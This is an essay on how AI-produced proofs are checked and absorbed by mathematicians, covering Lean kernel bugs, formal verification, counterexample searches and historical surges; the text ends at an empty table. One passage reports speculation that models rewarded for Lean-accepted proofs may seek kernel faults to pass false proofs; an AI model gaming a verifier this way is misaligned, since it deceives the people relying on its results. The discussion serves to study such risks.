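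Lean's developers posted a fix on 28 July, within an hour of receiving a report of the fault, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean stores each proof in full so that other programs can check it, which uses a great deal of memory. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, a pioneer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, compared this practice to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel.

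Within two days, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more faults in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. De Moura also explained that the Collatz disproof had needed two unrelated faults, one in the kernel and one in nanoda. The fault in nanoda had already been fixed by then, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

DeMillo and Lipton blame the episode on blind spots that the checkers shared. This explanation is wrong for nanoda but right for a third program, lean4lean, which had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Different checkers add protection only where their authors worked separately.

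People were unlikely to run into these faults while writing ordinary proofs, but AI systems might go looking for them. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager between two people who work outside the big laboratories, a bettor named Max reasons that companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, so a model that finds a way to get a false proof accepted earns the same reward. Max also thinks it unclear whether OpenAI found all of its reported faults on purpose. Kumar believes the timing of the Collatz disproof was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's fault.

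The repairs went beyond the individual faults. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a whole project with all of them, as de Moura reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote one of the new kernels, con-leche, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner of the Lean organisation. It comes with a formal proof that whatever it accepts is free of contradiction, provided that set theory is. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a fault, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, where the same fault is very unlikely to exist.

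DeMillo and Lipton object that this merely moves the trust somewhere else. They also worry that one false theorem in a shared library would let people prove anything. If 0 = 1, for example, then multiplying both sides by any number shows that every number equals 0. The danger is real, but a formal library is much easier to clean up than the published literature. Con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so after each repair the developers can rerun the check and see which theorems fail. When Severi's claims of the 1920s turned out to have gaps, geometers had to work out by hand which later results depended on them.

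### When the code and the paper part ways

The formal proof may also take a different route from the written one. Suppose a paper claims that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², but only checks the cases 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Lean will reject this argument, but an AI formalising the paper can write its own correct proof by induction, using *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². Lean will accept that proof because the theorem is true, but the paper's argument is still invalid.

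Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that something similar happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still established, because Lean accepts the proof. But Lean's check does not show that the 166-page paper is correct, which matters to a mathematician who wants to use a lemma from it, as Zariski once used a claim from Severi.

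Flyspeck likewise left the original written proof unchecked. A certificate can even make an error in a written proof less likely to be found. If somebody had been able to certify the four colour theorem in 1879, the certificate would have been valid because the theorem is true, and mathematicians would have had less reason to look for the error in Kempe's argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text. A faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in the prose, and they show that doing so in general is even harder than deciding, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop, which no program can do. But this doesn't show that AI systems must mistranslate the typical paper. Programmers can likewise know that most of their own programs will stop, even though no method works for every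 program.

### AI as a referee

AI can also look for errors in ordinary papers without formalising anything. In spring 2025 the best models found only about a fifth of the known serious errors in a set of published papers. Models have improved a great deal since. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a Proofs and Prompts post, describes a search by MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics. Tim Gehrunger, who wrote the post, was one of the five researchers involved.

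They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from preprints and search for explicit counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. An "edge" case is one where the author's meaning is clear but the literal statement fails, as when Fermat's Last Theorem is stated without the word "positive". A minor error has a simple repair, while a major one forces the author to rework a central claim. The paper counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

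| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (36%) | 83 (61%) |
| Edge case | 183 (28%) | 30 (22%) |
| Minor error | 200 (30%) | 22 (16%) |
| Major error | 39 (6%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Total papers | 656 | 137 |

Two major errors is a small number to draw conclusions from. But at the old rate, 137 papers would be expected to contain about eight, and the chance of two or fewer would be only about one in a hundred.

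Gehrunger offers two explanations. Some authors probably ran an AI check before posting and fixed the errors it found, as many colleagues told him they now do. Alternatively, recent papers are partly AI-generated, and models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments written by models. More than a quarter of the preprints posted in August and September acknowledged using AI.

The first explanation seems more likely to account for most of the fall. The search tested theorems, and a false theorem has the same counterexamples however polished its proof is. The second could still contribute if AI-written papers contain false claims whose counterexamples are harder to construct. To separate the two, specialists could check a sample of papers from each period by hand. If they found as many errors in the recent papers as in the older ones, the fall would not reflect a real improvement.

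Even a perfect search for counterexamples would miss many bad proofs, because a true theorem with a faulty proof has no counterexample. It would have missed the errors in Kempe's 1879 paper and in Enriques's and Severi's proofs of the Fundamental Theorem. The 6% therefore counts only false theorems, and the share of papers with a serious gap in the argument could be much higher.

The edge cases also affect formalisation. In more than a quarter of the older papers, the main problem was a theorem that is false as written, but whose intended meaning is clear to a sympathetic reader. An AI that formalises such a paper has to decide what the author meant, and somebody has to check that decision.

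### What computing power can and cannot buy

Companies can run more formalisation, kernel checks and counterexample searches by buying more chips. The same chips generate the proofs, so this part of checking capacity can grow as fast as the supply of claims if companies choose to pay for it. OpenAI's October release suggests that companies don't always wait for these checks to finish.

A person still has to read the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends that the verifier check the answer and the human check the question. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually judge a statement quickly if Mathlib already has the definitions. At half an hour each, the 722 October results would take one person about 45 working days, compared with 1,100 to referee them at First Proof's pace. But this estimate assumes that each result has a short formal statement, and many don't.

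Where Mathlib lacks a definition, somebody must check a new one, but only once. In May 2026 de Moura said that fewer than 1,000 definitions separated Mathlib from full coverage of modern research mathematics. If each took a specialist a week to check, the whole job would take about 20 work-years, as much as Flyspeck. That would be little work for the entire subject, and it makes Kallel and El Louadi's assumption of a fixed bottleneck look too pessimistic. But a week may be too short for some definitions, judging by the 5,600 lines behind the classification, and AI systems can write new definitions faster than anyone reviews them.

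There may not be enough reviewers either. Most people who can judge a formal statement learned how by formalising proofs themselves. Hariharan's team had set aside part of the sphere-packing project for a student's undergraduate thesis, but Gauss finished that part first.

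## Does a checked proof become usable knowledge?

A computer can confirm that a theorem is true even if nobody understands why. Mathematicians can cite the theorem, but they can't adapt its proof to their own problems until somebody explains it. Explaining it takes time and willing readers, and both have run short before, when a field received more correct results than its members could absorb.

### How Thurston emptied a field

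William Thurston started working on foliations as a graduate student around 1970, when they were a popular subject. A foliation slices a space into layers, as one can slice the surface of a doughnut into circles. Slicing the surface of a ball into curves always leaves at least one bad point. Thurston found that a closed space of any dimension has a foliation with layers one dimension lower than the space exactly when a generalised version of Euler's V − E + F is zero. This number is 0 for the surface of a doughnut and 2 for the surface of a ball.

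Thurston's theorems were correct and other mathematicians accepted them, but within a couple of years people began leaving the field. Colleagues told him, as a compliment, that they were giving or receiving advice to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped choosing the subject, and before long Thurston left it too.

Thurston blamed the way he wrote and what he had left for others to do, not a lack of good questions. The subject was young, so its members had no common training, and his papers drew on ideas he had picked up from other people without explaining them. He also included hints that most readers could not interpret, such as that a certain quantity "measures the helical wobble of a foliation". He had assumed that people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed credit for theorems to get jobs.

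A few years later he took a different approach, putting most of his effort into explaining how he thought about three-dimensional spaces. He had conjectured that these spaces can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and had proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. Every couple of months he mailed course notes to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars worked through them, and readers typically told him they loved the notes but had spent three weeks on the details of one section.

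Thurston was also slow to publish theorems he could already prove, so that others had room to find their own proofs and get credit. By 1994 the field was thriving. He expected that a proof of the full conjecture would not simply extend his own, and Perelman's proof in 2002 and 2003 did use a very different method.

The comparison relies on Thurston's memory and his judgement of his own work. Jaffe and Quinn had described the later episode more critically, as a claim whose proof never fully appeared and which became a roadblock for other people. Three-dimensional geometry also has more neighbouring subjects than foliations do, so it might have attracted many mathematicians whatever Thurston did. *As Thurston Says*, a critique of how scholars use his essay, adds that mathematicians' opinions about proof are varied and unstable, which makes it risky to generalise from one famous opinion.

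His point about credit has other support, however. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes how, shortly after quitting academia, he added his best theorem to the last slide of a talk as an informal remark. He hoped that a young mathematician would work out the details, but he now thinks that announcing the result "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

### What the Soviet mathematicians did to American ones

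A larger and better-measured case began when the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet government had restricted mathematicians' contact with the West for decades, and Soviet and Western mathematicians had specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s Soviet authors published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 on statistics. About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians then emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. From 1992 to 2008 the 336 averaged 27 papers each, while established American mathematicians averaged seven.

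Hardly anyone had foreseen the Soviet collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with these newcomers in mind. This let the economists Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), compare Americans whose work resembled Soviet mathematics with those whose work did not, before and after 1992. They measured the resemblance as the overlap between how each American's papers and Soviet papers were divided among 63 fields. For example, if half of Soviet papers were on differential equations, 30% on probability and 20% on statistics, while an American's shares were 20%, 30% and 50%, the differences would be 30, 0 and 30 points. Half their sum is 30 points, so the overlap would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

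Borjas and Doran also used the correlation between the two sets of shares. By that measure, an American with complete overlap published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than one with none, which adds up to 2.2 papers by 2008, a third of the average American's output over the period. But few people were close to complete overlap. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers.

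The damage was concentrated among the quarter of Americans with the most overlap, who published 15% to 18% fewer papers that ranked in the most cited tenth, depending on the measure. Complete overlap tripled the chance that a mathematician with less than ten years' experience would stop publishing in any given year. The estimated effect on more experienced mathematicians, by the same measure, was small and uncertain.

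Borjas and Doran also used careers before 1992 to predict how many papers Americans would publish each year from 1992 to 1999.

| Group | Predicted papers per year | Actual papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter with least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
| All established Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
| Americans and Soviet émigrés together | 9,482 | 9,245 |

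The émigrés' 371 papers a year made up for part of the drop in American papers, and the remaining gap is within the margin of error. Citations to the combined work were slightly higher than predicted, but not significantly. So American mathematics gained a group of outstanding people without clearly producing more. Some of the shift in the table may reflect American interest moving away from Soviet-style subjects anyway, since the group with the least overlap did much better than predicted. Borjas and Doran tested for this by allowing each field its own trend, and the losses remained.

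They attribute the result to a lack of growth in faculty jobs, journal space and the time leading mathematicians had to read. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that award PhDs rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. Losses were also larger in countries that took in more émigrés and whose mathematicians published more alongside foreigners. These two factors account for 74% to 81% of the variation among the ten largest countries, but that is a small sample. Across 26 countries, they account for 17% to 37%.

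Other studies suggest that newcomers can help. Fabian Waldinger found that doctoral students did worse after leading scientists fled Nazi Germany, which implies that those scientists had helped them. In 2014 Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger reported that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the chemical fields where German Jewish émigrés worked. This was mostly because the émigrés drew new researchers into those fields, and the inventors already there did not become more productive. That fits Borjas and Doran's explanation, because firms that expect to profit from an idea can hire more inventors, while the number of mathematics professors barely changed.

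Some Americans did benefit. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might help. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, knew how to approach it. The 2.8% of Americans who wrote papers with émigrés avoided the fall in highly cited work, but did not produce more of it than before. They may also have been unusual to begin with.

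Unlike an émigré, an AI model does not occupy a professorship, and thousands of mathematicians can consult it at once, whereas only a few could consult Reshetikhin. But OpenAI released almost twice as many manuscripts in one day as the émigrés published in the United States in a typical year of the 1990s. If the Americans lost out mainly because jobs were scarce, AI will do less harm than the émigrés did, unless universities cut posts. It will do more harm if the main cause was scarce attention. The study does not separate the two causes well enough to show which mattered more.

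Young mathematicians have noticed the risk to jobs. Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Ken Ono, who had left academia for Axiom Math, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be entering a profession that no longer exists. The audience was angry, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

### Proof as a social process

In a 1979 article, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticised a movement in computer science that hoped to make software as reliable as mathematics by formally proving that programs meet their specifications. They argued that a proof is a message to other people, and that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading it, criticising it, generalising it and using it in their own work, rather than through formal proof. Most theorems never get that far. The article quoted the mathematician Stanislaw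 Ulam's estimate that about 200,000 were published each year, most of which others ignored. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought a formal proof about a payroll program could never earn trust, because nobody would want to discuss thousands of lines of formal reasoning about it.

They were largely wrong about trust. In 2011 a team at the University of Utah used random programs to test eleven C compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions. Every compiler failed on some of the programs, but the team found no errors in the formally verified part of one called CompCert. The formal proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture also settled doubts that remained after years of reading.

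In November 2026 DeMillo and Lipton applied the 1979 argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, raising objections about specification, regress and utility. Specification (whether the coded definitions are right) and regress (who checks the checker) both affect whether to believe a theorem. The utility objection applies even if the definitions are correct and the software is flawless. In that case, they argue, a reader gains only a single bit of information, verified or not verified. They think a proof is valuable because people can use its techniques on other problems. If a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from a manuscript, they say, its utility is "effectively zero".

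"Effectively zero" is too strong. Thurston, who agreed with them about understanding, noted that people sometimes want a validated result that they can quote and rely on without learning the proof. Group theorists have used the classification of finite simple groups this way for forty years. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians can already build on an unproved conjecture by stating it as an assumption. That works for a mathematician building further results, but it doesn't help somebody who needs the conclusion itself. For example, we know that primes are very evenly spread if the Riemann hypothesis holds, but we can't conclude that they are until somebody proves the hypothesis.

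The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture shows how much understanding adds, because the mathematicians who built on it could start from a digested version. Without that version, the disproof would still have spared people from trying to prove the conjecture, but it probably would not have led so quickly to the result on sums and products.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, makes a better case for understanding than DeMillo and Lipton do. He argues that one can't separate useful answers from the reasons for them, because people who lack the reasons don't know what to ask. Suppose an engineer asks whether the equations for a new wing have a steady solution, and a machine returns a verified proof that they do. The wing may still shake itself apart, because a steady solution can be unstable, so that even a slight gust disrupts it. Someone who understood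 the equations would have asked whether the solution was stable. Verified answers are safest for people who already understand a subject, which limits how far such answers can replace understanding.

DeMillo and Lipton also propose that a company choose one important theorem and send someone to explain it and answer questions at an American Mathematical Society meeting. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts for short talks. The talk would show whether anybody at the company understands the proof, and a bad performance would somewhat damage the company's reputation. But this can't work for a whole release, because 722 ten-minute talks would take 120 hours.

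### What solving a problem used to measure

Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech three days after the October release. He had planned it more than a year earlier as a talk on machine-assisted proof, but wrote afterwards that recent events had changed it significantly. In the lecture, Tao (2026, *Math 2.0*) argued that the institutions of traditional mathematics, or Math 1.0, assume that proofs are scarce. Solving a hard problem usually required expertise, so universities and prize committees could reward solutions and get understanding along with them. A teacher who marks homework to see what pupils have learned similarly assumes that they had to learn the material to do it, which fails once a machine can do it for them.

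AI came to mathematics early because anyone can check a proof objectively, proofs need no laboratory, and AI companies can train on an enormous digital literature. Tao thinks that continuing to optimise only for solved problems is now "actively harmful". In Math 2.0, mathematicians would use AI to support their community and the understanding that lets others apply mathematics well. He also worries that undigested AI solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating proofs of the same theorems.

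DeMillo and Lipton object that Tao has mistaken prize-hunting for ordinary scholarship. They point to Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg, who earned high regard for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others had proved it. But such cases concern celebrated theorems. Thurston complained in 1994 that the emphasis on credit for theorems was holding mathematics back. Bessis says his most useful contribution was a pair of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal, while the theorem he proved with one of them made his reputation.

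Tao finds it harder to say what to reward instead. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes videos about mathematics, suggests giving academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations. A proof can open with a strange definition and justify it by what follows, but a motivated explanation introduces a new idea only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. The author may start with a simple attempt, show where it fails, repair it and run into the next difficulty. Sanderson's test is whether the reader can see where each idea came from.

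Good work of this kind exists, but it takes a lot of time. The Fields Medal winner Timothy Gowers edited *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, in which experts introduce more than two dozen active fields. He estimated that it took half his working time for about five years. Gowers said that he felt free to take it on because he already had the medal.

Sanderson concedes that nobody will ever write a program that checks motivated explanations the way Lean checks proofs. Hiring committees would have to use their judgement, which leaves more room for fashion and favouritism than counting theorems does. The new measure could also fail in the same way as the old one if AI learned to produce motivated-looking explanations as easily as it now produces proofs.

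### Could AI do the explaining?

An AI that explained proofs well would remove much of the difficulty. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they could begin to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true. Few authors have time to write a separate account for each audience, but a model could do it in minutes and then answer questions.

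AIs have so far done a poor job of explaining their proofs. The First Proof referees were unhappy with how the AIs explained their solutions. The number theorist Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written" despite some tremendous ideas. But OpenAI produced those papers in bulk, mostly from single prompts, so they are weak evidence of how well a model could explain a proof if someone asked it to teach. Researchers could test this by giving one group of graduate students an AI's account of a new proof and another group an expert's account, then asking both to prove a variation that neither account covers. If the groups did equally well, machines could do most of the writing.

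Even a perfect explanation takes time to read. Thurston's subscribers had an inspiring guide and still spent weeks on single sections. AI can therefore speed up digestion only to the extent that writing explanations, rather than reading them, is the bottleneck. If machines wrote the explanations, people would also lose the work for which Sanderson wants them to get credit.

Some results may be used without any human reading them. In OpenAI's October release, one machine result already built on two others. For an AI system, a checked theorem with a precise statement may be usable knowledge as soon as the check finishes. DeMillo and Lipton would not call this process mathematics, but it could still produce true theorems that people want. Errors in meaning would be harder to catch, though, if nobody read the intermediate steps.

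### Changing what mathematicians reward

Calegari considers the October release a watershed and thinks mathematicians should spend less energy on the companies' behaviour than on hiring, publishing and teaching, which they control. He quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who works on percolation and found that the release included a claimed proof of every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Calegari responds that central problems only mark the edge of what people understand. He writes that solving all of them in number theory, his own area, would not finish the subject, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

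He takes the classification of finite simple groups as a warning, because mathematicians lost interest in the subject although good questions remained, such as why the Monster exists. He wants mathematicians to do for the October papers what Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon did for the classification, to count such work in hiring, and to avoid declaring any subject finished. He also hopes AI will let specialists range more widely, since he has often seen mathematicians unable to explain to colleagues in neighbouring fields why their work is interesting.

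The example shows how hard the advice is to follow. Rewriting the classification has taken more than forty years, and a few established experts have done most of it. OpenAI's release covers 372 problems, and the people with the most time to digest them are young and need jobs soon. A department that hired for exposition while its rivals still counted theorems might also lose standing with the committees that compare them, so few departments will want to go first.

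Mathematicians' organisations have mostly responded with statements. A broad consultation led to the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics in June 2026. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao urged the profession to decide for itself where to use AI rather than let "external actors" set the rules (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists declared that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult as widely as for the Leiden Declaration.

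In early October, the logician Avigad wrote in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) that he found the tone of mathematicians' responses generally positive, which surprised people he met from technology start-ups. Ben Green opened a Royal Society meeting in late October by saying that a golden age was possible but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports a packed hall and more than 750 people online. Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a report the same month. Tao's *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026) quotes the report's priorities, which include independent verification, research assessment and publication.

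The *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* has accepted an article on what would make an illustration rigorous. *Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) presents illustration as one of the things mathematicians do besides writing proofs. But declarations and lists of priorities do not oblige journals to publish such work or departments to hire for it.

Paying for more people would directly ease the shortage of attention. Universities tried that during the Soviet influx. Arthur Jaffe, then chair of mathematics at Harvard, and Harvard's president, Derek Bok, asked 54 foundations to help bring the newcomers into American mathematics, and all refused.

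## Which past surges are sound reference classes?

Journals and universities would plan better if they knew how long results like those in OpenAI's October papers usually go unchecked. Earlier surges are a useful guide only if they resemble this one, and people who have compared AI with the past disagree about which ones do.

### One claim, several records

In August 2025 Kontsevich and three co-authors posted a proof about cubic fourfolds. One could estimate the chance that it is right from how often preprints by Fields medallists hold up, how often proofs that borrow from string theory do, or how often specialists end up accepting a paper that they still don't understand after four months. The paper belongs to all three groups, and they would probably give three different estimates.

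The probability of a statement can change depending on how one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference class problem (Hájek 2007). In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the problem affect several definitions of probability, including the subjectivist one, which treats a probability as a person's degree of confidence. The usual view is that only frequentists have the problem, because they define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. But people who want past cases to guide their confidence also have to choose the cases.

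*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem, though those tools can't settle any single case. A hospital that gives thousands of patients a 30% risk of an illness can check whether about 30% of them fell ill, and adjust its estimates. Half a dozen surges in mathematical output over three centuries are too few for this kind of check.

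### Reference class tennis

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how suddenly AI would change the world, and their posts later became a book. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013) wrote that Hanson looks for a trend in the past and extends it, while Yudkowsky reasons from how things work.

Hanson extrapolated from a series of growth modes. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson concluded that in the next mode the economy would double every week or two. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he conceded that such a theory is harder to test than one in physics, but wrote that economists often have useful things to say about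 unprecedented situations.

Yudkowsky replied with a parable, which Hanson summarised on the blog Overcoming Bias. In it, Plato trusts only outside views, finds it obvious that death is like sleep, and concludes that our souls exist in the house of Hades. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* makes the argument directly. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished one day early, as they had the time before. The outside view works there because the old essays resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Growth modes don't meet that condition. When another writer classed AI with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true, Yudkowsky said he could equally well class it with the origin of life. He called this "reference class tennis" and suspected that people choose the class that supports what they already believe.

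Hanson replied that he had never claimed that one projection settles the argument. He sees inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views rely on surface features that people already know to be useful, while inside views rely on concepts about inner workings and on longer chains of inference. He thinks the main question is how well grounded the concepts are.

Even if one accepts the reference class, Hanson's numbers support a range of forecasts. Growth sped up about 150-fold from brains to hunters, 270-fold from hunters to farmers and 57-fold from farmers to the present economy. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives doubling times from three to fourteen weeks.

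Yudkowsky's condition seems the right test for a numerical forecast. Past surges in mathematics fail it, since calculus and the classification of finite simple groups have little in common. Hanson's reply suggests it is still useful to compare past surges on features anyone can look up.

### The comparisons mathematicians draw

Avigad opens his essay on the future of mathematics with the philosopher Howard Stein's remark that the subject had a second birth in the nineteenth century. Avigad's main example is Bernhard Riemann's lecture on the foundations of geometry, published in 1868, after Riemann's death. The lecture introduced manifolds, a general notion of curved space, but mathematicians made them fully rigorous only in the twentieth century. Felix Klein, who read the lecture when young, remembered finding much of it obscure.

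Avigad uses the example of Riemann to show what AI still lacks. The AI solutions so far combine existing techniques. A training process that rewards finished proofs could not have rewarded Riemann's choices, because their benefits took decades to appear. The nineteenth century is therefore a poor guide to how fast people can check AI proofs of old conjectures. It would be a better guide if AI began to produce new concepts, whose benefits could take half a century to appear.

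Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, changed what he compared AI to as the models improved. When he thought AI could solve problems at about contest level, he told Epoch AI that it was on a continuum with Google Scholar and earlier computing, and doubted that it raised productivity by more than a percent or two. Older mathematicians had told him that Google helped them too, though the effect is hard to find in any measure of output. After AI systems solved more than half of the first ten First Proof problems in February 2026, Litt wrote that AI was very likely "bigger than the computer", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

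Computing offers one reference class with a good forecasting record. Litt told Epoch AI that computational number theorists estimate how much computing a problem needs, then extrapolate the growth of computing power to predict the year it will be solved. These predictions are reasonably accurate. One such problem is writing a given whole number as a sum of three cubes, where mathematicians know roughly how hard each case is. The method needs a known procedure and a smooth trend, but when an AI looks for a proof, nobody knows in advance how much searching it will take.

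The night before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tristan Buckmaster wrote that mathematics had reached its Deep Blue–Kasparov moment. Buzzard had earlier told Live Science that AI in mathematics was where chess programs had been a few decades ago, before a computer beat the best human. Buckmaster explains in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026) that he chose the comparison partly because Deep Blue was a special-purpose IBM machine that the public couldn't use, whereas a phone now plays far better chess. He expects the computing behind the Navier–Stokes proof, which cost millions of dollars, to become affordable in the same way.

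Buckmaster also says that chess survived computers partly because people enjoy watching other people play, whereas nobody would watch two Fields medallists prove a theorem on a livestream. He thinks mathematics will last because people want to understand it. Chess is also not a useful reference class for checking proofs, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won, so chess computers never created a backlog of results to check.

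Klowden and Tao argue that earlier tools changed how scholars communicate, while AI changes how they create. They count the printing press among the earlier tools because people still wrote what it printed. This argument rules out such tools as reference classes, but not calculus or computer proofs, which produced results. More specifically, Klowden and Tao argue that AI separates the finished product from the thinking that used to go into it. Appel and Haken's program had already done this for one theorem in 1976, but AI does it across most of mathematics, and for the written argument as well as the calculations.

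### Five criteria

Each of these comparisons uses one feature. The table below uses five, chosen because each affects how long claims wait to be checked or how many errors remain.

Five questions help determine whether a past surge is a sound reference class. The first is whether the surge sped up proving or only conjecturing, since conjectures create no backlog if authors label them as conjectures. The second is whether checking capacity could grow along with the claims. The third is whether there was an independent check, such as the physicists' curve count that exposed the error in the geometers' computer program. The fourth is how many people could read the results. The fifth is whether anyone recorded failures, because otherwise nobody can work out an error rate.

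| Surge | Proving or conjecturing | Could checking grow? | Independent check | Readers | Failures recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus, from 1684 | Solving problems by an unproved method | Slowly, since it needed new definitions | Yes, arithmetic and astronomy | Many | Some, as published paradoxes |
| Italian geometry, about 1890 to 1940 | Both, often without labels | Barely, since it took a trained eye | Rarely | Few | Poorly; Fano avoided Morin's error without a warning |
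| Schemes, from 1958 | Both, with labels | Yes, seminars trained readers | Yes, counts of solutions | A growing school | Open conjectures stayed marked as open |
| Physics predictions, from 1979 | Conjecturing | Partly, since famous problems drew provers | Yes, simulations and second calculations | Many, in two fields | Partly; people remember the successes |
| Computer proofs, from 1976 | Proving | Yes, once proof assistants were good enough | Yes, separate programs and formal proofs | Few, and none for the computations | Mostly, including bugs and the referees' doubts |
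| Classification, about 1955 to 1983 | Proving | Not until AI | Partly, through constant use | About a hundred, later a handful | Poorly; specialists played down the quasithin gap |
| Soviet émigrés, from 1992 | Proving | Barely, since posts hardly increased | Only the usual referees | Specialists in the same fields | Nobody measured them |
| AI, 2025 and 2026 | Mostly proving | Yes for formal checks, much less for reading | Yes, where there is a formal proof | Few for each result | Partly |

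Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI's scattered successes sit in "a big sea of unreported failures". OpenAI's October release was better, because the company said how many problems it had tried. But according to Leech and colleagues, it published prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

No earlier surge matches AI on all five criteria. For results with a formal proof, computer proofs are the closest match because machines can do most of the checking in both cases. The October papers without formal proofs look more like the Italian school's, since both present claims as theorems that few people can judge. But OpenAI publicly withdrew its faulty papers within a day, whereas Severi's errors stayed in textbooks. The Soviet émigrés are the best match for how long mathematicians take to read and use the results, because the number of readers barely changed then either.

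The physics predictions are easier to forecast from because they have clear dates. But they match AI proofs poorly on the first criterion, since the physicists published predictions and left the proofs to mathematicians. Working through the lags between prediction and proof still shows how a forecast from past cases behaves.

### A forecast from the lags

The five physics predictions that mathematicians proved took 2, 5, 9, 23 and 27 years. The median is nine years, so the simplest forecast is that specialists will accept the typical claim made in October 2026 around 2035.

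Five cases give too little precision for a useful forecast. If the five are random draws from some larger group, each has an even chance of falling below that group's true median, so all five fall on the same side of it with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in sixteen. We can therefore be about 94% confident that the true median is between 2 and 27 years, the lowest and highest of the five values.

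The method also predicts its own data poorly. Forecasting each lag from the median of the other four gives 14 years for Cardy's formula, which actually took nine, and seven years for the Liouville formula, whose proof took 23. Across all five, the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about three.

The long proofs and the computer proofs give different answers. Their lags depend on when specialists are considered to have accepted the result. The table dates acceptance to the second proof of the four colour theorem in 1997, the full publication of Hales's proof in 2006 and the quasithin papers of 2004. These dates are judgement calls, so the last column gives the time to a formal proof, which has a definite date.

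| Result | Years to acceptance | Years to a formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kepler conjecture | 8 | 16 |
| Four colour theorem | 21 | 29 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 21 | 43 |
| Median | 14.5 | 22.5 |

Changing the reference class raises the forecast from 9 years to 14.5, and changing the end point raises it to more than 22. Pooling the physics predictions with the acceptance dates brings it back to 9.

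### Claims that never got a proof

These lags cover only claims that somebody eventually proved, which causes survivorship bias. For example, the physics median excludes the proposal by Strominger, Yau and Zaslow about the cause of mirror symmetry, which had gone at least 22 years without a general proof.

The table shows how the median lag changes as we add hypothetical predictions that are similar to the five proved ones but were still unproved after 27 years.

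| Unproved claims added | Median lag in years |
|---|---|
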